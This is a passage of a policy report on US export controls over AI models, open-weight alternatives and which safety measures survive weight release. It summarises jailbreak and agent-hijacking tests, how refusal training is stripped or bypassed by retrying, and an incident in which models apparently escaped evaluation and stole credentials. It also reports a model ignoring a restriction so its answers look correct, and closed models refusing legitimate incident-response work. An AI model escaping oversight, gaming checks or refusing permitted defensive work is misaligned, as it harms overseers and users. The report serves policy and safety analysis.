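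Gordon reported that Japan, which had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American developer, to strengthen its cyber defences. For that work, a capable American model that Washington might restrict could still be better than a Chinese one that Tokyo doesn't trust. On LaunchLemonade, a platform for companies in regulated industries, Claude and ChatGPT were still the most used models in July, although GLM-5.2 had reached the top five.

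The available evidence suggests that the June order had at most a small effect on which models customers used, and that price explains most of the switching between models. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of frequent controls, since customers have seen only one brief order.

### A study that could settle it

The five claims about customers need data on individual customers, which market shares can't supply. The study needs a group that the order threatened and a similar group that it didn't. American companies are the best candidates for the second group. Anthropic cut them off too, but the order was not aimed at them, and a later one could exempt them again. The steps would be:

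1. Take companies that were using closed American models in the spring of 2026, and measure what share of their AI spending went to those models each week.
2. Match each foreign company with an American one of similar size, in the same industry and with similar use.
3. Measure how each group's share changed between the weeks before 12 June and the months after 1 July.
4. Subtract the American change from the foreign one.

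Price cuts and new models reach foreign and American companies at about the same time, so subtracting the American companies' drop from the foreign companies' drop removes most of their effect. If the foreign companies' share fell from 80 to 65 percent and the American companies' from 80 to 70, the order would account for about 5 points of the foreign companies' 15-point drop.

The result would be credible only if the two groups had been changing at the same rate before June, which the researchers could check. It would also tend to understate the effect, because some American companies became nervous too. Foreign companies might have been reacting to other US government actions that summer, so the researchers would need to ask a sample of them why they moved.

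OpenRouter can evidently separate American companies from others, since CNBC published its figures for American companies. But its users are the customers most willing to switch, so the study would also need billing records from American developers and cloud companies. A rougher version of the study could use monthly foreign revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI.

The researchers should also record where each customer went. Anthropic would lose a German company that replaced Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, but the company would still depend on an American developer, so they should count it separately from one that moved to GLM-5.2.

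## What developers and governments build so as not to depend on US models

In the weeks after the June order on Anthropic's models, developers in Beijing and Tokyo and the city government of Rio de Janeiro each released an alternative to American models. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that all three were responses to the order, but the makers had started earlier. Rio's municipal technology company, IplanRio, presented a family of six open models on 2 April, according to Rio de Janeiro City Hall (2026). The Tokyo company, Sakana AI, had a web page for a test version of its product in April. The order seems to have helped the makers promote their products more than it led them to build them.

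### GLM-5.2

Z.ai advertises GLM-5.2 with the words "no regional limits, technical access without borders" on the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM 5.2 FP8*. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, reported that subscribers got the model on 13 June and that Z.ai published the weights on 16 June. The weights are under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the files, and the US government can't withdraw them.

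Open-weight models still need chips to run on. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, so a copy compressed to one byte per parameter would need six Nvidia H200 chips to hold it in memory. A bank outside China that wants to run its own copy will probably buy American chips.

It isn't clear which chips Z.ai trained the model on. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that the company disclosed little about how it trained GLM-5, an earlier version. BIS put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, but the listing doesn't stop anyone from downloading its models.

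### What Fugu Ultra runs on

In its launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" and cited the order on Fable and Mythos as proof that access can disappear overnight.

Fugu Ultra is an orchestrator, a language model that gets other models to do most of the work. It handles a request in four steps:

1. It writes a plan of up to five subtasks.
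2. It assigns each subtask to a model in its pool and decides which earlier answers that model may see.
3. The chosen models carry out the subtasks.
4. The answer to the last subtask goes back to the customer.

At launch the pool included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026). All three are closed American models, and the Commerce Department could have tried to restrict any of them with a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic. *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* reports that the pool also held some undisclosed open models, though Sakana's announcement listed open models as planned additions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions in many subjects, the three American models shared the work about evenly.

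Sakana responds that the models are swappable, so Fugu can route around any company that cuts off access. That would help if one company dropped out, though Fugu would probably perform worse, especially without Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Fugu Ultra scored 73.7 percent, while Opus 4.8 alone scored 69.2, GPT-5.5 58.6 and Gemini 54.2.

Swapping helps much less if one government restricts several companies. If each of the three has a 5 percent chance of a restriction in a given year and the restrictions are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 8,000. If a single policy would hit all three together, the chance is 5 percent, the same as for a customer with one supplier. The real chance is somewhere between the two, but OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request only two weeks after the order on Anthropic, so assuming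 independence looks too optimistic.

Sakana has since changed the pool. Version 1.1 still ran on "the latest frontier models", according to Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*. The current product page, *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, describes version 2.0 as a swappable pool of "open and specialized models" that "does not rely on individual proprietary frontier models". That could mean the pool has no closed American models, or only that Fugu Ultra could work without any one of them. Sakana lists three models that are not in the pool (Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) but doesn't list the ones that are.

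#### Two slogans

Sakana's slogan and the "ITAR-free" label both advertise freedom from US control, but in both cases the first products didn't live up to the claim. Thales Alenia Space relied on its suppliers' classifications, and the mistake in its Spacebus satellites stayed hidden for more than a decade. Buyers could have found the problem with Sakana's product immediately by reading its technical report, which named the American models.

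With version 2.0, the claim may now be true, but customers can't check it. Sakana doesn't disclose which models handle each request, and customers can remove models from the pool in the ordinary Fugu but not in Fugu Ultra. To prove the claim, Sakana would have to name every model in the pool, show that the weights of each are public, and identify whose servers and chips run them.

Even that would not prove the slogan as worded, because "without the risk" is a prediction about what governments will do, whereas "ITAR-free" described the contents of a satellite. Other governments also have rules, and Sakana doesn't yet sell Fugu in the European Union because it is still working to comply with EU data protection law.

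### Projects that build on Qwen

Rio de Janeiro's city government did only the last stages of work on its model, which derives from Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The city merged Qwen3.5 with another model, Nex-N2-Pro, by combining their weights into one set, and then trained the result to imitate a stronger model, according to Prefeitura do Rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*. Nex-N2-Pro's developer had also made it by training Qwen3.5 further, according to Hugging Face's *Nex-N2-Pro*.

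The city credited Qwen from the start but left out Nex. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a post on an independent programmer's blog, reports that Nex's developers analysed the published weights and concluded that Nex's model was the main component. The city then added the credit, apologised, and said it had mistakenly uploaded the merged version instead of the finished one. It has not named the stronger model, which might be American.

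Anyone with the three files can check a simple merge. If the city mixed the two models in a fixed proportion *a*, each weight in the result should satisfy:

a = (Rio − Qwen) ÷ (Nex − Qwen)

Suppose a weight is 0.20 in Qwen, 0.30 in Nex and 0.26 in Rio's model. Then *a* is 0.6. If the same proportion turns up across billions of weights, chance can't explain it. Further training blurs the pattern, so the test works best on an unfinished model like the one Rio uploaded. Unlike buyers of ITAR-free satellites, who had to rely on certificates, users of open weights can sometimes trace a model's ancestry themselves.

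Prefeitura do Rio (2025) announced that IplanRio had arranged a cooperation agreement between the city and X, the research arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, so Rio was not trying to avoid American technology in general.

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think also build on Qwen, though K2 Think's base may have changed in later versions. Some governments build on Chinese models as a hedge. Sharma (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Southeast Asia's leading regional models have mixed American and Chinese bases to avoid depending on either country. Omran Sharaf, the Emirates' assistant foreign minister, described its goal to Axios as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners", which stops short of complete independence.

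### Mistral and South Korea

The French company Mistral trains its own models, and in late October 2026 it released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, The Next Web reported. Mistral trained its previous large model on Nvidia chips. After the June order, the consultant Paul Triolo told Gordon that companies and governments would consider Mistral, the Canadian company Cohere, and capable Chinese models.

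South Korea has a state-backed national competition to develop Korean-language models. Days after the order, Sung Kim, the founder of the Korean AI company Upstage, said the country should "become as self-reliant as we can". South Korean institutions had been among those with access to Anthropic's Mythos.

### Who could interrupt each project

Downloaded weights keep working, but a government can still interrupt a hosted service, the supply of chips or the next release. The table shows the main ways it could do so. "Probably American" is inferred from the fact that American companies design nearly all the AI chips in data centres.

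| Project | Who made the base weights | Whose chips trained it | Who serves it | Who could still interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Not clear | Z.ai, or anyone with a copy | China (next release), US (American hosts, chips) |
| Fugu Ultra at launch | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, at least in part | Probably American | Sakana, calling other companies' models | US (closed models), Japan (Sakana) |
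| Fugu Ultra 2.0 | Undisclosed | Not clear | Sakana | Japan, and others depending on the pool |
| Rio 3.5 | Alibaba | Not clear | Anyone with a copy | China (next Qwen), US (chips) |
| Singapore's national model | Alibaba, for the version on Qwen | Not clear | Anyone with a copy | China (next Qwen), US (chips) |
| K2 Think | Alibaba, at least at first | Not clear | Anyone with a copy | China (next Qwen), US (chips) |
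| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Probably American | Mistral, or anyone with a copy | France and the EU (Mistral), US (chips) |
| South Korean competition | Korean developers | Probably American | Depends on the entry | South Korea (funding), US (chips) |

None of these projects is clearly free of US influence at every layer. GLM-5.2 comes closest if its users run it on Chinese chips, but then they depend on China instead. Rio's model and the Qwen-based versions of the Singaporean and Emirati models have replaced an American base with a Chinese one, but their users still mostly need American chips. Mistral and the South Korean developers depend on neither country for their weights, though they probably depend on at least one of them for chips. Fugu Ultra did not have the independence its developer claimed at launch.

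In 2025, Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that used the Chinese model DeepSeek on Huawei chips instead of an American model or chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day amid US pressure, according to Sharma, and the US did not need an export rule for this.

### The next release from China

Sharma argues that countries become dependent on the next release of Chinese weights, not the weights they already have, because a model that was good this year may be poor next year. Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its developers' most advanced models. A country that moved from Claude to Qwen to escape American export controls could face Chinese ones.

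Sharma compares this with telecommunications. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in credit to build a national network, without requiring it to liberalise its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. With AI, free weights take the place of cheap credit, and the Chinese companies earn money from cloud services and other related products. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to attract customers to its cloud.

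The comparison is weaker for models, which are easier to replace than networks. Replacing a network means climbing towers and removing radios, and the American programme to take Chinese equipment out of rural networks has cost far more than Congress first planned. Sharma accepts that for now a ministry could retrain on an American model within a few months, and that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Dependence on a Chinese model family will deepen if engineers, software and adapted models build up around it. DeepSeek has already released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers could run its latest model on the day it came out.

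### Why American developers publish weights

The June order also put pressure on American developers, because an order like it can lock their own engineers out of their best models. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. Up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading developers are foreign-born, though many have become citizens or permanent residents and so are not "foreign persons" in law.

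Publishing a model's weights would solve the problem of restrictions for that model, but not for the unreleased models that researchers mostly work on. It would also cost a company that sells access to the model far more than the occasional restriction does.

Releasing an open model costs much less for a company that earns its money elsewhere. Nvidia sells chips, and anyone who runs an open model needs them. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 550 billion parameters. The testing firm Artificial Analysis called it the most capable open American model so far, though it trailed China's Kimi K2.6, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu adds Nvidia Nemotron*. Sakana AI announced that it was adding Nemotron models to Fugu, so a product marketed as independent of Washington now uses an American model that export controls don't cover.

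Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026 and presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models, The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*. Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Each passed task was therefore about 87 percent cheaper, assuming the failures led to no further costs. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two other coding tests.

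These releases look more like a response to Chinese competition than to export controls. But they give foreign buyers American models that Washington can't withdraw. Like Qwen users, these buyers can keep their copy but have no guarantee of getting the next model. Even the American defence contractor Palantir has urged customers to use open-weight models so that they can "control their fate".

### Is a national model worth building?

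Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and "synchronized mediocrity", Axios reported. He was promoting American AI to allies, but the charge of mediocrity has some support. In mid-2026 GLM-5.2 was the best open model on AA-Briefcase, a test of how well AI agents produce business documents. It scored 1,266 points, against 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,587 for Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. If the points work like chess ratings, GLM-5.2's document would beat Opus 4.8's about 37 percent of the time and Fable 5's about 14 percent. A national project with less money and experience than Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, would probably do worse.

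Many governments could afford the computing to train a single model, so that cost is not the main obstacle. Z.ai trained GLM-5, the earlier model, on 28.5 trillion tokens, with 40 billion parameters active for each token. By the arithmetic BIS used in 2025, that takes about 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion operations, or 6.8 × 10^24. At 40 percent of peak speed, 3,000 H200s would need a little over two months, which would cost about $12 million if each chip rents for $2.50 an hour. This leaves out failed experiments, later training, data and salaries, which can cost much more, and a government would have to pay again for each new model.

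Supporters reply that nobody can withdraw weights that a country owns, but the same is true of weights it has downloaded. A ministry that wants to protect itself against another order like the one in June can store a copy of GLM-5.2, Ergo or Large 4 and rent or buy the machines to run it, without training anything. Beijing's talk of controls makes storing a copy more urgent, because a later ban wouldn't affect copies already abroad.

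A national project protects against the possibility that American and Chinese developers both stop publishing good weights. The country would then need people who know how to train a model, and they are hard to find quickly. Adapting foreign open models teaches some of those skills at much lower cost, though not how to train a large model from scratch. South Korea's competition could be worth its cost for the engineers it trains, even if most of its models are mediocre.

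## What safety measures stop working when a model is downloaded

If a ministry stores GLM-5.2 on its own machines, neither the US nor the Chinese government can take the model away. For the same reason, nobody outside the ministry can fix that copy, see how people use it or switch it off. Copies that criminals store on their own machines are also beyond outside control.

AI developers rely mostly on seven safety measures. They test a model before release, train it to refuse harmful requests, filter requests and answers, check who their customers are, monitor for misuse, repair faults after release, and withdraw the model if they have to. If a developer publishes the weights, it can apply only the pre-release testing and refusal training to every copy.

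### Which measures need control of the weights

In pre-release testing, a developer tries to misuse its own model and measures its dangerous abilities, then decides whether to release it. Open developers can do this too. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But an open developer that finds a fault the day after launch can't fix it for everyone the way a closed developer can.

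Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so every copy includes its effects, but anyone who has the weights can change them again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. Customers of a closed service can only try to get around refusals through prompts.

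The other five measures work only if someone, such as the developer or a hosting company, stands between the user and the model or can replace the copy the user runs.

| Measure | Closed service | Open model on a commercial host | Open model on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Developer, which can act on later tests too | Developer before release, host before offering it | Developer, before release only |
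| Refusal training | Customers can't change it | Customers can't change it, but the host can | User can remove it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer | Host, if it chooses | Only if the user installs them |
| Customer checks | Developer | Host, if it chooses | None |
| Misuse monitoring | Developer | Host, if it chooses | None from outside |
| Repair after release | Developer, for everyone at once | Host, for its own customers | Only if the user installs a new version |
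| Withdrawal | Developer | Host, but other hosts may continue | Impossible |

Z.ai said that only verified users would get GLM-5.3's most sensitive cybersecurity functions, through a "trusted access" programme, Baptista and Chen reported. Z.ai can enforce that on its own service, but anyone who downloads the weights gets every ability they contain. The programme could therefore restrict downloaders only if Z.ai had left the sensitive abilities out of the public version, and later tests of that version suggest that it hadn't.

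### One request through three deployments

Someone who wants to break into a hospital's patient database might tell a model that the job is a security test and ask it to write the tool.

On a closed service, a user first needs an account. A filter reads each request and may block it or pass it to a weaker model, as Fable 5's filters did. If the request gets through, the model may refuse it, and another filter may block the answer. If the model still produces the tool, the developer can notice a pattern across the user's requests and close the account. The developer can also train a new filter to block the method the user relied on, as Anthropic did in June. These measures can fail, since people can open new accounts under false names, but an attacker has to get past several of them and may lose the account partway through the job.

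When a commercial host runs an open model, the model's developer is not involved. The host has the customer's payment details and can filter requests, read logs and close accounts, but unless a law or contract requires these measures, it decides how much to spend on them. Many companies host the same open models, so a customer turned away by one can try another, and companies that take safety seriously can lose business to less careful ones.

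When a model runs on the user's own machine, nobody else sees the requests. Refusal training is the only safeguard left, and the user can remove it. The main difficulty is getting the hardware. Many attackers would have to rent chips to run a model as large as GLM-5.2, so a cloud company would have their account and payment records. But a company that rents out a whole server doesn't normally read what the customer types into programs running on it.

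### What government testers found

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, published the first large comparison in autumn 2025. It tested DeepSeek's models against three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. According to the summary by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, both figures are for requests that used a common jailbreak, so they don't show how often either group would have answered the same requests asked plainly.

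CAISI also tested the models as agents, which read emails or documents and act for a user. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

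The two results concern different victims. A model that answers malicious requests endangers other people, and its user may want it to answer them. An agent that strangers can hijack endangers its own user, who has no reason to weaken its resistance. Downloading a model therefore doesn't in itself make it easier to hijack. The 12-fold difference probably comes from how DeepSeek and the American companies trained their models, and it matters most to ordinary businesses that switch to DeepSeek.

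#### GLM-5.2

By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 30 cyber requests, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI made each request plainly, then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both ways, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The tasks didn't state a malicious purpose, and the model refused none of them. An attacker could therefore get much of the same help by leaving out the motive. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

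GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as closed American models.

These tests compare the first and third columns of the table. CAISI downloaded the Chinese weights and ran them on its own servers without added filters, as a self-hosting user would. It tested the American models with their public safeguards in place. It did not test Z.ai's service or any other host, where the results might differ. It also left GLM-5.2's refusal training intact, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

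The design also can't separate the effect of openness from that of the developer's safety effort, since every open model in the comparison was Chinese and every closed one American. GLM-5.2 was as open as DeepSeek's models but still refused most plainly malicious requests, so a developer's effort seems to matter until someone alters the weights. Running the same tests on an American open model, such as Amazon's Ergo or Nvidia's Nemotron, would help separate the two effects.

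#### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot published its weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. What it could do was limited mainly by its abilities. In a simulated break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers had deliberately built a way through it.

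Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, and that the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and chose the attacks, so their comparison with Claude needs some caution.

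The AI security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular used Z.ai's officially released weights, so Z.ai's two-week delay doesn't seem to have produced safeguards that stop this kind of work, though outsiders can't know how the model behaved before the delay.

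Irregular also found a problem that affects honest users. It told GLM-5.3 not to output code it had memorized in training, but the model repeatedly did so and got the right answers that way. A company that checked only the answers would not have noticed. Irregular advised companies to monitor the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and to test how reliably it follows restrictions before giving it more freedom. A company that runs the model itself has to do all of this work, whereas the developer of a closed service may do some of it.

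### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Some researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive when users alter the weights. One approach is to train the model so that later attempts to restore harmful behaviour fail. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined published methods of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. A safeguard can therefore pass its developers' tests because they tried too few attacks.

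Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, since a model that refuses to share knowledge still has it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models from scratch. When they then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. The filtering did not reduce their abilities in other subjects.

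The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let them search for it. They also had only 6.9 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 has more than a hundred times as many. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related science, and nobody can tell from the small models whether it would.

Filtering training data also works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can remove papers about dangerous pathogens and still have a good coding model, but the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the knowledge needed to write and repair it. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, remembered code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined. Removing open-source code from the training data would make the model far less useful to programmers.

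In July 2026 AISI wrote that no current approach guarantees safety, although combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk. An open developer's only reliable choice is therefore whether to publish a particular model.

### What users and researchers gain

AISI doesn't conclude that developers should stop publishing weights. It lists privacy and the freedom to adapt a model as benefits, and says some safety research needs the weights, including part of its own work on how models function internally. Access to open-weight models is also more dependable. The June order interrupted AISI's evaluation of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, while CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it for as long as it wanted.

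Defenders of computer systems may need open models for a more urgent reason. In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, then collected passwords and other credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. The company had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions to find out what the AI system had done.

The staff first sent the log to leading closed models, but those services blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours work that usually takes days. The attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company.

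Fortune (2026) later reported that the closed models that refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that the attack came from OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The OpenAI models escaped during OpenAI's own evaluation. A closed developer's customer checks and account bans don't help when the developer itself is running the model.

Other security workers have had the same trouble with filters. Krell, an analyst at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he still used Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of attack code. David Sacks argued more broadly after the Hugging Face incident that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026).

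Sacks's argument is strong for tasks that open models already do well, such as reading attack logs. A filter that blocks these tasks hinders defenders but does little to stop attackers, who can use GLM-5.2. The argument is much weaker where closed models are clearly ahead, because the filter withholds something that attackers can't get elsewhere. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and recommended that defenders have a suitable open model ready before an incident.

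Closed developers could also vet defenders in advance. Anthropic reports that its Project Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But an invitation-only programme doesn't help a small company that hasn't been vetted and needs to respond to an intrusion immediately.

### How much harm can switching add?

A calculation with invented figures shows when a move to open models would increase misuse. The unit is one successful misuse of a closed model.

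1. People make 1,000 attempts to misuse a closed model, which blocks 95 percent of them. The harm is 50.
2. A fifth of the attempts move to an open model. The other 800 still face the closed model's safeguards, and 40 succeed.
3. The open model blocks only 10 percent of the 200 attempts that moved, so 180 succeed.
4. The open model is 60 percent as useful to the people misusing it, so those 180 count as 108.
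5. The total is 40 + 108 = 148, almost three times the original harm.

If *u* is the usefulness of the open model, the move breaks even when an average attempt does the same harm in both places:

0.90 × *u* = 0.05, so *u* = 0.056

The move therefore reduces harm only if the open model is less than about 6 percent as useful. The share of attempts that move affects the size of the increase or reduction in harm, but not this threshold. CAISI's 2025 figures for jailbroken requests give a similar threshold of about 9 percent (8 ÷ 94).

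| Change to the example | Harm (50 before the move) |
|---|---|
| None | 148 |
| Only 2% of attempts move | 60 |
| The open model blocks 70% | 76 |
| Users remove its refusals completely | 160 |
| The open model is 5% as useful | 49 |

#### Whether misusers had already left

The example counts only people who were still trying to misuse the closed model. Anyone a closed service blocks 19 times out of 20 has had a strong reason to look for another model since at least 2025, regardless of US policy. If most of these people left long ago, a new control would cause few of them to switch, and the second row of the table is closer to the truth.

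Some serious attackers did stay with closed models. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies using Claude to run attacks. Those attackers may have stayed because no open model was good enough, a reason that has since weakened. Nobody can count how many have left, because closed developers detect misuse by monitoring, and no equivalent exists for a model running on someone's own machine.

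#### Whether misusers move like other customers

The example is misleading if its 20 percent comes from figures for ordinary customers. When a start-up like Lindy moves from Claude to DeepSeek to save money, the number of people trying to break into hospitals stays the same. The start-up's agent may be easier for strangers to hijack, and the closed model's developer can no longer see what the agent does, but that is a different and probably smaller harm.

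Export controls may be more likely to drive away honest customers than dishonest ones. If a developer has to refuse foreign users, a Kenyan accountant will probably obey and find another model, while a criminal can give a false name and address. Safeguards affect the criminal more, because they block most of what he wants and hardly inconvenience the accountant. Usage figures from a marketplace such as OpenRouter are therefore very weak evidence of where misusers went.

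#### How useful the open model is

In July 2026, 60 percent looked too high for the hardest attacks. The most severe outcome in ExploitBench is running any code the attacker likes on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat.

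Even so, no successes in 41 tasks is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent. The closed models succeeded 49 percent of the time, so Kimi K3 could have been up to 14 percent as useful as they were for these attacks, more than twice the break-even figure. The result is good evidence that Kimi K3 was much less useful, but it doesn't show that switching was harmless.

Open models also catch up with closed ones quickly. In August Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, against 78.0 percent for Mythos 5. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If that pattern holds, a closed developer's safeguards keep a given ability from most attackers for about half a year. AISI describes this period as time for defenders to prepare.

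Many crimes don't need the hardest attacks. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that a private agent could help with many ordinary steps of a break-in. For that work, an open model could be nearly as useful as a closed one, and cheaper. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

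#### Repeated attempts

The example assumes 1,000 attempts, but people who run their own model can try as often as they like. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

If each attempt to get past a closed service's filter has an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who can try 20 times has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64). If monitoring leads to a ban after three tries, the chance is only 14 percent. A commercial host that copied the filter without the customer checks and monitoring around it would therefore get much less protection.

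#### How much of the move is due to controls

The example gives the harm from switching, whatever its cause. Price explains most of the measured switching, and the June order had at most a small effect. If controls caused a twentieth of the switching in the example, they would account for about 5 of the 98 extra units of harm.

Closed developers' filters may push some users away more than export controls do. Hugging Face and Krell both chose older or open models because of refusals. Misusers have even more reason to leave when filters tighten, so a stricter filter can increase total harm. Suppose there are 1,000 misuse attempts, and each causes 1 unit of harm if it gets past the closed model's filter, or 0.54 units on average if it is made on the open model. If the closed model blocks 95 percent of the attempts made on it and a tenth of all attempts have moved to the open model, the harm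 is 45 + 54 = 99. If the developer raises the blocking rate to 99 percent and this drives a fifth of all attempts to the open model, the harm is 8 + 108 = 116.

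## Who can still require safety measures, and how controls could be written

Governments can make AI developers take precautions without using export controls. The European Union, China and several American states require developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report accidents, and some of these laws cover open-weight and foreign models. The duties fall on companies that develop or offer a model, so someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately has almost none.

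### Laws that cover open or foreign models

The EU's AI Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, so it applies to Z.ai and Moonshot as well as Mistral. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. For models with "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires risk assessment, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), incident reporting and cybersecurity. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. It can fine a developer of such models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

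The Act's open-source exemption is fairly narrow. A developer that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence doesn't have to write the technical documentation or inform companies that build on the model. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. It loses the exemption if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk because of their abilities or number of users. Its July 2025 guidelines don't treat a licence as open if large users need a separate commercial agreement, so Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably wouldn't qualify.

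Z.ai's GLM-5 could fall on either side of the EU threshold, depending on how much computation its later training used. By the arithmetic BIS used in 2025, its main training run took about 6.8 × 10^24 operations, two-thirds of the threshold. If later training added 50%, the total would be 10.2 × 10^24, just over the threshold, and Z.ai would have to test the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission would have to rely largely on Z.ai's own count of operations.

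A developer can also try to stay out of the EU's jurisdiction. Tencent's licence for several of its Hunyuan models excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the European market takes on the developer's duties. This is the "ITAR-free" approach in reverse, since the developer avoids a foreign law by refusing the customers that would bring it under that law.

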